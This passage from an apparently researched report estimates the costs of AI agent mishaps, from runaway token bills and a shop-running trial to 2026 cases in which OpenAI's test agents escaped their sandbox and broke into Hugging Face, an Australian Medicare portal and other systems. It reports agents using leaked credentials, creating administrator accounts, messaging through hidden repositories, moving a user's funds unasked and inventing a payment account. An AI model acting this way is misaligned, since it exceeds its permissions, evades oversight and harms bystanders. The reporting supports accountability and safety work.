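The result depends on who draws up the list of necessary factors. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, two months before the outage, and Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company, argued that compulsory peer review needs the people Amazon had been laying off. Amazon denies that the cuts led to more disruptions. If short staffing were added as a fifth factor, Kiro's share would fall to $26,500, even though Kiro had done the same thing.

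Amazon's main defence is that any tool or a manual action could have caused the same outage. This is a reason to compare the agent with people, but the comparison depends on how often people make such mistakes, not just on whether they could. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is relevant, but it would be much more convincing if the company published the number of mistakes and the number of changes for both AI tools and people. AWS reviews its operational failures internally, so it is well placed to count the mistakes.

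Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that AI tools produce more code faster and may disrupt how companies check it. If an agent makes errors at the same rate per change as an engineer but lets the team ship twice as many changes, the team will have twice as many outages, and a comparison per change would attribute none of the increase to AI. The company also gets twice as much work done, so the extra outages may be worth it.

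Which rule to use depends on the decision. A firm choosing between agents and engineers should compare the two on the same work, including the value of any extra output. A firm that already uses agents and is deciding where to spend on prevention should ask how much each fix would save, and it hardly matters for this whether the outage was "AI error" or "user error". In the invented example, a narrower role or a compulsory review would each have saved the full $130,000, and faster recovery would have saved $120,000.

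The comparison with people also helps with the retail incident, where the last-action rule attributes none of the loss to AI because an engineer made the change. If the engineer would otherwise have read the outdated wiki page and believed it, the AI tool added nothing to the loss. If the page showed an old date that the tool left out of its answer, the tool may have caused most of the loss.

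## Cases with a sum attached: bills, transfers, trades and refunds

Most of the deletions and outages described so far have no monetary figure attached. A smaller group of cases does, usually because the agent handled money directly or ran up a metered bill. The reliability of a figure depends on who recorded it. A court or tribunal tests the sum against evidence from both sides. A ledger, such as a payment record or a shop's accounts, is good evidence of the direct loss but omits other losses. A victim's own statement can be honest and still wrong about the cause. The weakest evidence is a retelling that names no source, which is how most readers encounter the best-known sum, $47,000.

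### Air Canada

In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 to a passenger, Jake Moffatt. After his grandmother died, Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. The award consisted of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

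The case is a borderline agent mishap. The chatbot sent a false message, as Cursor's support bot did, but Moffatt had asked for advice and bought the ticket himself. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.

This sum is the most reliable one here, and it is very small. It leaves out the time Moffatt spent pursuing the airline, the airline's costs in fighting the claim, and any losses to other passengers who got the same answer and didn't sue.

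### An unauthorized transfer and a trading loss

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), Halamish and Tokarev, researchers at the data security company Cyera, retell a bug report that a Claude Code user filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. The user had asked the agent to close one cryptocurrency position on the exchange Bitget. The agent wrote and ran code that also moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital token meant to be worth one dollar) from the user's spot wallet to their futures wallet. This was nearly all the user's available balance.

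Both wallets belonged to the user, so the transfer itself cost nothing, but it did increase the risk. Money in a futures wallet can serve as collateral for leveraged bets and be lost in a price swing. The actual loss would be any market losses before the user moved the money back, plus any fees. Halamish and Tokarev give no figure for either, so the $1,446 is the amount put at risk, not a measured loss. They classify the case under poor access control and don't include it among their examples of financial harm.

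Halamish and Tokarev also write that an autonomous trading agent running on GPT-5 lost 62% of its allocated capital in 17 days. They don't say whose capital it was or how much. The description closely fits Alpha Arena, a public contest that the company Nof1 ran in autumn 2025. Nof1 gave GPT-5 and five other models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, and GPT-5 lost about 62%. If they mean this contest, the loss was roughly $6,200.

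The identification changes what the percentage is evidence of. Nof1 put the money at risk on purpose, and the agent had permission to trade. Two of the six models finished with a profit, so quoting only the worst result overstates what trading agents usually lose. Seventeen days of leveraged trading is also too short to separate bad judgment from bad luck. Much of the lost money went to whoever took the other side of the trades.

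Details that only Halamish and Tokarev report should be treated with some caution, because their summary of the PocketOS case, published a month after the recovery, still says some recent data was permanently lost. Both Crane and Railway contradict this.

### How an agent runs up a bill

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a unit of text of a few characters. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it sends the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, step *n* sends about *n × k* of them, and the total after *n* steps is about:

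*total input tokens ≈ k × n² ÷ 2*

Ten times as many steps therefore cost about a hundred times as much. At $3 per million input tokens and 1,000 new tokens a step, 100 steps cost about $15 and 1,000 steps about $1,500, ignoring the discounts that some providers give for repeated text. The total grows more slowly once the conversation fills the model's maximum input, because each step then costs about the same.

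*60% of My $312 Anthropic Bill Came From One Silent Loop*, by the developer 강해수, describes an agent that kept retrying a failed tool call with its full history attached. It sent about 18,000 tokens each time for a task that needed 3,000 or 4,000. Nothing crashed, and the ordinary logs recorded success. The retries came to about $187 of the month's bill, though a working agent would have spent some of that anyway. calderbuild's *The Day My “Intelligent” AI Agent Spent $847 Calling APIs* (2025), also written by the person who paid, describes an agent that called paid online services in a loop.

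Accounts of larger losses are less careful. AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* describes a command that told Claude to check for new code submissions every 30 minutes. According to the article, the loop ran 46 times over 26 hours, not just overnight, and a second session left open in the background added to the bill. If the loop had caused the whole $6,000, each check would have cost about $130 on average, so the second session may have cost more than the loop.

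Some large bills aren't mishaps. Fortune (2026) reported that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found out from his phone that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000, which he called "pretty annoying". The agent had been doing the work he gave it, but he was poorly warned of the cost. The provider charged his card automatically in steps of $1,000, so the charge may have included credit he hadn't used yet.

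It can also be unclear who paid. Halamish and Tokarev list agents built with OpenClaw, a tool for running autonomous agents, that used $1,000 to $5,000 of computing a day on $200-a-month subscriptions. If the subscription price was fixed, the user lost nothing and the provider bore the difference. They also mention a coding agent whose retries cost $4,200 in three hours, but they don't name the developer or the company.

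### The $47,000 loop

In the usual version of the story, four agents built with LangChain, a software kit for building agents, were working on market research when two of them got stuck in a loop. One asked for clarification, the other replied with further instructions, and the first expanded its work and asked for confirmation. This went on for 11 days before anyone noticed, and the bill was $47,000.

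The story leads back to the engineer Teja Kusireddy. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names him and cites his article *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*, published by Towards AI. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it to a post on the blogging site Medium, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to a company called GetOnStack. These versions give the same weekly bills to the dollar, so they almost certainly come from the same account.

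That makes it the victim's own account, which is better evidence than a rumour. But GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent exactly this kind of failure, and ZenML warns that the account also serves as a sales pitch. The four weekly bills were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 and leave $21,342, or 45% of the $47,000 total, unexplained. A fifth week at a slightly higher rate would account for the gap, but ZenML says the total built up over four weeks. An invoice would settle this, but none of the retellings reproduces one or names the company that issued it.

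The sum is possible. Spread over 11 days, it comes to about $178 an hour. At $3 per million tokens, that would pay for about 300 calls an hour, or one every 12 seconds, each processing a 200,000-token conversation. Two agents could keep that up, particularly if several copies of the conversation were running.

Later versions of the story added details and certainty. Anhaia noticed that the Medium post says only that there were four agents, while Tech Startups gives each one a role. *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, August 2026) calls the case "documented" and says the task should have taken an afternoon, though ZenML describes a service that had been costing $127 a week. Kelly, writing for the company Waxell, dates the loop to November 2025, which is when the press report appeared. Several of those repeating the story also have something to sell. RapidFlow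 Automation builds agents for businesses, Anhaia was promoting a guide to agents, and Goryachev offers advice to executives.

Halamish and Tokarev count three separate incidents with bills of $47,000: a LangChain research pipeline, a "multi-agent system", and a data-processing loop that made 2.3 million calls in one weekend. Kusireddy's system fits the first two descriptions, so they are probably the same event. The third is described differently, at about two cents a call, but they give no source for it, and the identical sum is suspicious. The three bills add up to $141,000, but the traceable evidence supports only one bill of at most $47,000.

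The bill also excludes the cost of recovery. According to ZenML, GetOnStack spent six weeks afterwards building monitoring and spending limits, which cost about $800 a month to run. Only part of this counts as a cost of the loop, because the work also became the company's product. RapidFlow Automation argues that a $50 limit on the system's spending would have stopped the loop within minutes. That is fair, since at $178 an hour the loop would have reached the limit in about 17 minutes.

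Similar stories predate language-model agents. According to one earlier claim, a dispatch bot cost an Australian telecom company millions of dollars. Nobody can check such a vague figure against a bill or separate wasted call-outs from lost business, so it is only of historical interest.

### Project Vend

Trials can avoid many of these problems, because the people running them track the money from the start. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people restocked the shelves. Anthropic reported that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to a little under $800.

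The steepest fall came when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes, which staff had been asking for as a novelty, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also let customers talk it into discounts and gave some items away. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, Claudius didn't take up the offer. This didn't reduce the shop's balance, but the missed profit of up to $85 was large next to its total loss of about $200.

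In a later phase, described by Anthropic in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking costs and a second agent acting as chief executive. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Since a refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it, a report that counted only discounts would have shown a large improvement.

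Unlike the runaway bills, Project Vend has a starting balance, a known period and a complete set of accounts. But it is only one shop, and its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing it. The loss also leaves out the cost of running the model and the hours people spent restocking and supervising. Paying for those hours could easily have cost more than $200.

### The Agent Money Benchmark

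*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), a larger trial of how agents spend a client's money, tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions that used live financial data, for 1,872 runs in total. The agents paid in USDC, another digital token worth about a dollar, on a real public blockchain. In each payment task, the client set a budget and asked for a calculation and an expense report, and the agent chose sellers and bought the data it needed. Software then compared the charges on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's report.

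Some dishonest sellers, for example, quoted more than their listed price or asked for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought. Agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for a second payment. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

Of the 960 payment runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those (12.4% of all runs) contained at least one payment or budget error. That average is not representative of any one model. Five models made no such errors, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made them in 35% of its tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks. Tasks built around dishonest sellers produced 107 of the 175 failures. It is debatable whether these count as mishaps, since a cheating seller is close to an outside attacker. In the other two groups of tasks, 68 of 648 runs failed,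 or about 10%.

The benchmark also estimates how much of every $100 an agent would waste if it spent half on payment tasks and half on research. Estimates ranged from $21.0 for Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.8 for GPT-6 Luna. These look like losses, but they depend heavily on a counting rule. The cost of a run is the price of the data plus the price of the inference, the computing needed to run the model. If a payment run contains any money error, the whole cost of the run counts as lost:

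*money loss per $100 = 50 × (cost of payment runs with a money error ÷ cost of all payment runs)*

In one published example, a client wanted three companies valued and some trades settled, on a data budget of $0.024. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made 12 purchases at $0.001 apiece. A seller then asked both to pay again for a filing they had already bought. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and passed, having spent $0.022 in total. Sonnet paid the extra $0.001 and failed, having spent $0.013, which was $0.009 less than Opus.

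Sonnet's payment runs cost $0.436 on average, nearly all of it for inference. If all 80 had cost exactly that and only one had contained a duplicate payment of $0.001, the rule would report a money loss of about $0.63 per $100. Counting only the duplicate payment would give about $0.0014, 436 times less. Sonnet's actual score for money loss was $15.3 per $100, but this does not mean that dishonest sellers took $15 of every $100 it spent.

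Chen and colleagues acknowledge this effect, and the rule is defensible. A client who can't trust the expense report may have to discard the work and redo it, which wastes the whole cost. But if the answer is correct and the client would accept it, the loss is a tenth of a cent. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these clients, so its figures work better as a ranking of trustworthiness than as an estimate of money lost.

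Research answers are counted more leniently, so one that earns 80 points out of 100 counts as 20% wasted. Even so, over $19 of Claude Fable 5.2's $21.0 is the cost of inference for research answers that missed points, and none of that comes from a payment error. Questions that cost more to answer also count for more. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available points when every question counted equally, but 65.5% when questions were weighted by what it spent on them.

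The three authors work for BlockRun, which runs the service they used to test the models. Each model attempted each task once. The budgets were a few cents and the sellers shared one wallet, so the test put little real money at risk. The benchmark counts attempts as well as errors, so it can give an error rate, which the public cases cannot, but it doesn't show a realistic loss per error. An agent that accepts a duplicate charge of $0.001 might also accept one of $1,000, or it might check larger sums more carefully. Nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

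### The sums compared

| Case | Sum | Who recorded it | What the sum leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot (borderline) | C$812.02 | A tribunal | Moffatt's time, the airline's costs, other passengers |
| Claude Code transfer | About 1,446 USDT moved, loss unknown | The user, retold by Cyera's researchers | Fees and any market loss; the money stayed in the user's accounts |
| GPT-5 trading agent | 62% of capital, perhaps $6,200 | A retelling without a source; probably a public contest | The contest's profitable models; gains to other traders |
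| Retry loop | About $187 of a $312 bill | The developer who paid | Time spent finding the fault; what a working agent would have cost |
| Unattended Claude loop | $6,000 | A retelling of the developer's account | How much of the bill came from a second session |
| LangChain agents | $47,000, of which weekly bills explain $25,658 | The victim, who had a related product to sell | Six weeks of new safeguards and their running costs |
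| Weekend data loop | $47,000 | A retelling without a source | The victim, the date and any refund |
| Australian dispatch bot | "Millions" | A retelling without a source | Everything needed to check it |
| Project Vend, first phase | About $200 | The shop's accounts, published by Anthropic | Model costs, staff hours, missed sales |
| Agent Money Benchmark | $21.0 to $70.8 "wasted" per $100 | Payment records and a scoring rule | The value of usable work in failed runs; losses at realistic scale |

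## What AI developers disclosed about their own agents' intrusions

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during training or testing. The cost of an intrusion is harder to establish than the cost of charges an agent runs up, because there is no bill. The evidence is split between the victim, who knows how much work the repairs took, and the developer, who has the logs of what the agent did. OpenAI published a lot about what its agents reached but very little about what this cost the victims, and the best-supported figures are for its own expenses.

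### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the agents then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for material related to their test exercises. They used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The break-in counts as an agent mishap because no outside attacker directed the agents, although Hugging Face treated it as a crime and reported it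 to the police.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July and revised its account several times before the full report.

Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, provided an outside check. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The researchers spent a total of six unpaid days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their remit also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Their work is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but they did not set out to audit the costs.

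### What the victims had to do

Hugging Face said on 16 July that the intruder had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained database credentials and dozens of keys to other companies' services. One agent had also copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face's list is probably shorter because the company published it while still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners.

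Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Fortune (2026), citing the company's later technical account, reported that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and only simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud services. So the direct loss was probably small. Unlike PocketOS, Hugging Face still had its data, and most of its costs came from investigation and repairs.

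According to Hugging Face, staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They worked "around the clock" and hired outside forensic specialists. Investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. Hugging Face said the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

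The statement does not include the cost, the staff hours or the length of any service interruption, though it includes an apology for "any disruption". As a hypothetical example of the likely scale of the labour, 20 engineers working 80 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $160,000, and 100 engineers working 160 hours each at the same rate would cost $1.6 million. Forensic specialists and lawyers would add to either figure.

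Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Any time users spent on this will never appear in financial records. For every 10,000 users who spent ten minutes on it, the total would be about 1,670 hours.

Some smaller victims had no part in the dispute between the two companies. OpenAI's agents stored stolen material in a customer's account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". They also took over an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal confirmed that its platform "and isolation were not compromised in any way", but that statement does not cover any time the application's owner may have spent cleaning up.

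### The $100 million request

The largest sum connected with the intrusion has not been paid. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes how Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the full records of the agents' actions and to commit "$100 million worth of computing power" so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. By late July OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither request, and Hugging Face had not sued.

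Delangue asked for $100 million in computing power for future work by a whole community, and he did not base the amount on his company's losses. A database that recorded that figure as the cost of the incident would probably overstate Hugging Face's repair costs many times over.

The Next Web points out that the request depends on how one describes the cause. Delangue called the event the first autonomous agent cyberattack, which supports asking for a contribution to defences across the industry. Some security researchers blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test environment, which would make it one company's mistake. The description affects what OpenAI owes the industry, but Hugging Face had to rebuild the same servers either way. Flaws in Hugging Face's own systems and users who had exposed their login details complicate attribution, although neither would have caused this loss if OpenAI's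 agents had stayed in their test environment.

### OpenAI's own bill

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff said they had spent 3 million GPU hours (one AI chip running for one hour) using AI to search more than 7 billion logs. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three experts on AI infrastructure what that computing time was worth. Their estimates ranged from $4 million to $15 million, or about $1.33 to $5 per GPU hour, depending on which chips OpenAI used. Forlini considered $7 million a safe estimate.

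OpenAI later said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs on a wider review of its records to look for other unintended behaviour by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is 168,000 GPU hours a day at about $2.98 an hour, well within the experts' range. At that price, the first 3 million hours would have cost about $8.9 million. The two figures are consistent with each other, although OpenAI supplied the quantities behind both. At $500,000 a day, the wider review would cost $15 million every 30 days, so its total cost depends mostly on how long it lasts.

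It is less clear how much of this cost is due to the Hugging Face intrusion, which is only one part of the wider review. That review covers months of records and has led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organizations. Forlini also notes that OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget. If so, the company may have spent little extra money but had to put off other research.

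On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. That must have delayed some research, but it also freed chips for other work. If OpenAI moved those chips to the log search, adding the price of the search to the value of the lost training would count the same chips twice.

OpenAI's account of its response also mentions outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, and a full rebuild of the affected computing cluster, database and storage. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI did not give the cost of this work or the hours it took. Computing time is easier to report because machines log it automatically, and publishing a large figure benefits OpenAI because it suggests a thorough investigation. Forlini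 connects OpenAI's handling of the incident with its planned stock market listing, where investors will ask whether they can trust the company.

Much of the expense may have been avoidable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July heavy activity by the agents knocked out the package software they were misusing, and OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online just over a day later. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Outsiders can't check that claim, but a day would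 probably have been enough to stop the test, which would have cost a tiny fraction of what the investigation did.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review also found an intrusion that the victim had not noticed. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

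OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He may have relied partly on OpenAI's review, so his statement isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

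On the available evidence, the incident cost patients nothing and cost the government mostly staff time. The agency's security staff checked the flaw, worked on it overnight, brought in penetration testers (who try to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and strengthened the portal. The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Information Age's timeline gives no cost for any of this work.

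Not all of this is a cost of the mishap, because the flaw existed before the agent found it and Services Australia would have had to fix it sooner or later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency. The agent could be credited with finding the flaw, as companies pay researchers to do, but researchers normally have permission or report flaws promptly, and OpenAI neither had permission nor reported promptly. The agent did cause the work of establishing what it had taken, and the delay probably made that work harder because investigators had almost three months of activity to consider.

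OpenAI's agents also reached other Australian government services. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* lists a crime mapping tool and a fire history service in New South Wales, and a health reporting system in Victoria. Information Age reports that agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. OpenAI said the agents saw no individual medical or criminal records in the crime tool and health system incidents.

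Some of the more than 100 organizations OpenAI notified may have lost only the time needed to read the notice and check. In a post quoted by The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, OpenAI said it notifies an organization when its models' activity exposes a possible vulnerability, even if it's unclear whether the information was meant to be public. The number of notified organizations could rise, since OpenAI expected to find more.

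### How long disclosure took

The two best-documented intrusions came to light very differently. All dates are from 2026.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim learned of it | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
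| First public statement | 16 July, by Hugging Face | By 24 September, by the prime minister |
| Time from intrusion to public statement | Five days from its start | About 14 weeks |

Hugging Face could respond quickly because it detected the intruder itself. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the intrusion to its own agents three days later, after an alert about separate agent activity inside its network. The two companies then found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

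In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported the intrusion at least 29 days after recording it. The wait may have been longer, because the tabled documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, and TechRadar gives both July and mid-August for the discovery. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner".

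Some of the remaining delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't open it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. Australia is now considering a law that would make companies report such incidents.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases, Forlini notes. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed them on 30 July. Its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Estimating the package's cost would require knowing what it did on each machine and how long the owners took to remove it. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents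 involving Australian government websites.

Neither company's search guarantees that outsiders will learn what it finds. In September a group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers could reconstruct the deleted posts only because the wiki had kept its edit history.

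## Injury, death and other harm to people

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the deletions, outages, bills and intrusions described so far. There seems to be no credible public record of any language-model agent causing a death or physical injury through an action it took with its tools. Counts of harm from AI include deaths, but those involve cars, weapons and conversations with chatbots. People harmed by agents have mostly lost time, belongings, privacy and reputation, and almost nobody has measured these losses.

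### Looking for deaths and injuries

The null result rests mainly on incident databases. The AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for May to July 2026 has 18 records in a group for systems that operate in the physical world, such as robotaxis, delivery robots, driver assistance and clinical navigation. Its February to April roundup has seven in a similar group. Neither group's description mentions software agents that work with files or accounts. Separate chatbot groups contain 11 and nine records, on matters such as self-harm, delusions and dangerous advice. The records the database files under *AI agent systems* include a Chinese espionage campaign and one of the intrusions by Anthropic's models, neither of which involved bodily harm.

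This is fairly weak evidence that no such injury has happened, because the databases depend on press reports and could miss a case that exists only in a court file or a health regulator's records. Indirect injuries are even harder to find. If an agent deleted a clinic's appointments and a patient's tumour went unnoticed for months, the clinic might record a missed appointment and never look for the cause.

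Even a record of no injuries would only put an upper limit on the risk. If *n* independent tasks cause no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence, so ten million harmless tasks would be compatible with a rate of three injuries per ten million. Nobody publishes *n* for agents in general, and the rule assumes that every injury became known.

An entry in the OECD's incident monitor shows how other deaths get into the totals. In the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026), the driver said driving assistance was on when his car left the road. The monitor's machine-written label calls the death "directly linked" to Autopilot, as if his account were confirmed. He may be right, but he had a reason to blame the car.

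The monitor also includes weapons. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) is labelled "Physical (death)", and the OECD's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Combat Robot Engages and Injures Russian Soldier* (2026) also classes its event as an incident. Neither is a mishap, because the people who sent the machines intended the harm. The summary in the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but the label below it refers to humanoid robots and, according to that label, the article described no realized harm. Anyone who filters the monitor by label could therefore miss a real injury and include a battlefield killing.

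### What the Standing General Order requires

Driverless cars are the only autonomous systems discussed here with public data on injury rates. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance under its Standing General Order. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, is meant to do all the driving under certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls steering and speed, but a human driver must stay attentive.

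Only companies named in the order have to report, and there were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They must report a crash on a public road if the system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and the outcome meets one of the thresholds below. The thresholds are from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025.

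| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Lesser property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

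The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash, whether from the car's sensors, a customer or a lawsuit. The company must report the crash even if it doubts the claim. This makes the reports quick and fairly complete but leaves many of them unverified. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that carmakers with good data links to their vehicles may report more crashes than those that rely on owners' reports. A low crash count for a driver-assistance system can therefore mean that the system is safe or that the manufacturer doesn't hear about many of its crashes.

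### Crash counts and fault

In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, NHTSA's Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA forecast about 5,425 reports of such crashes a year and another 3,704 for driver assistance. The forecast for automated driving looks high, since Waymo, by far the largest operator, filed 68 reports for June 2026 by EVwire's (2026) count, or a little over 800 a year at that pace. NHTSA made the forecast to estimate paperwork, so it shouldn't be read as a count of crashes.

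Most of these crashes are minor. In Los Angeles County, Waymo reported 69 crashes in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Just over 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, 15% caused possible injuries, and under 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

Crash reports also don't assign fault. In one reprinted by The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo in Atlanta had stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street when the truck's trailer hit it. The Waymo's passenger was taken to hospital with alleged minor injuries. Wiacek found that the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of crashes with the system engaged. In 256 of 262 rear-end crashes involving an automated vehicle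 without a safety driver, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos: a collision of at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo in San Francisco, one in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, and one in Dallas involving a pedestrian. According to the newspaper, Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. If that is right, none was an agent mishap, although a database that records involvement regardless of fault would count all three.

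The order also misses some injuries the vehicles cause, because it defines a crash as a physical impact. A passenger or test driver hurt by sudden braking isn't covered if the car hits nothing. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, TechCrunch used workplace-safety data to show that dozens of test drivers at Waymo and Amazon's Zoox suffered injuries such as sprains and whiplash in 2025, most often because of sudden stops.

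### Injuries per mile

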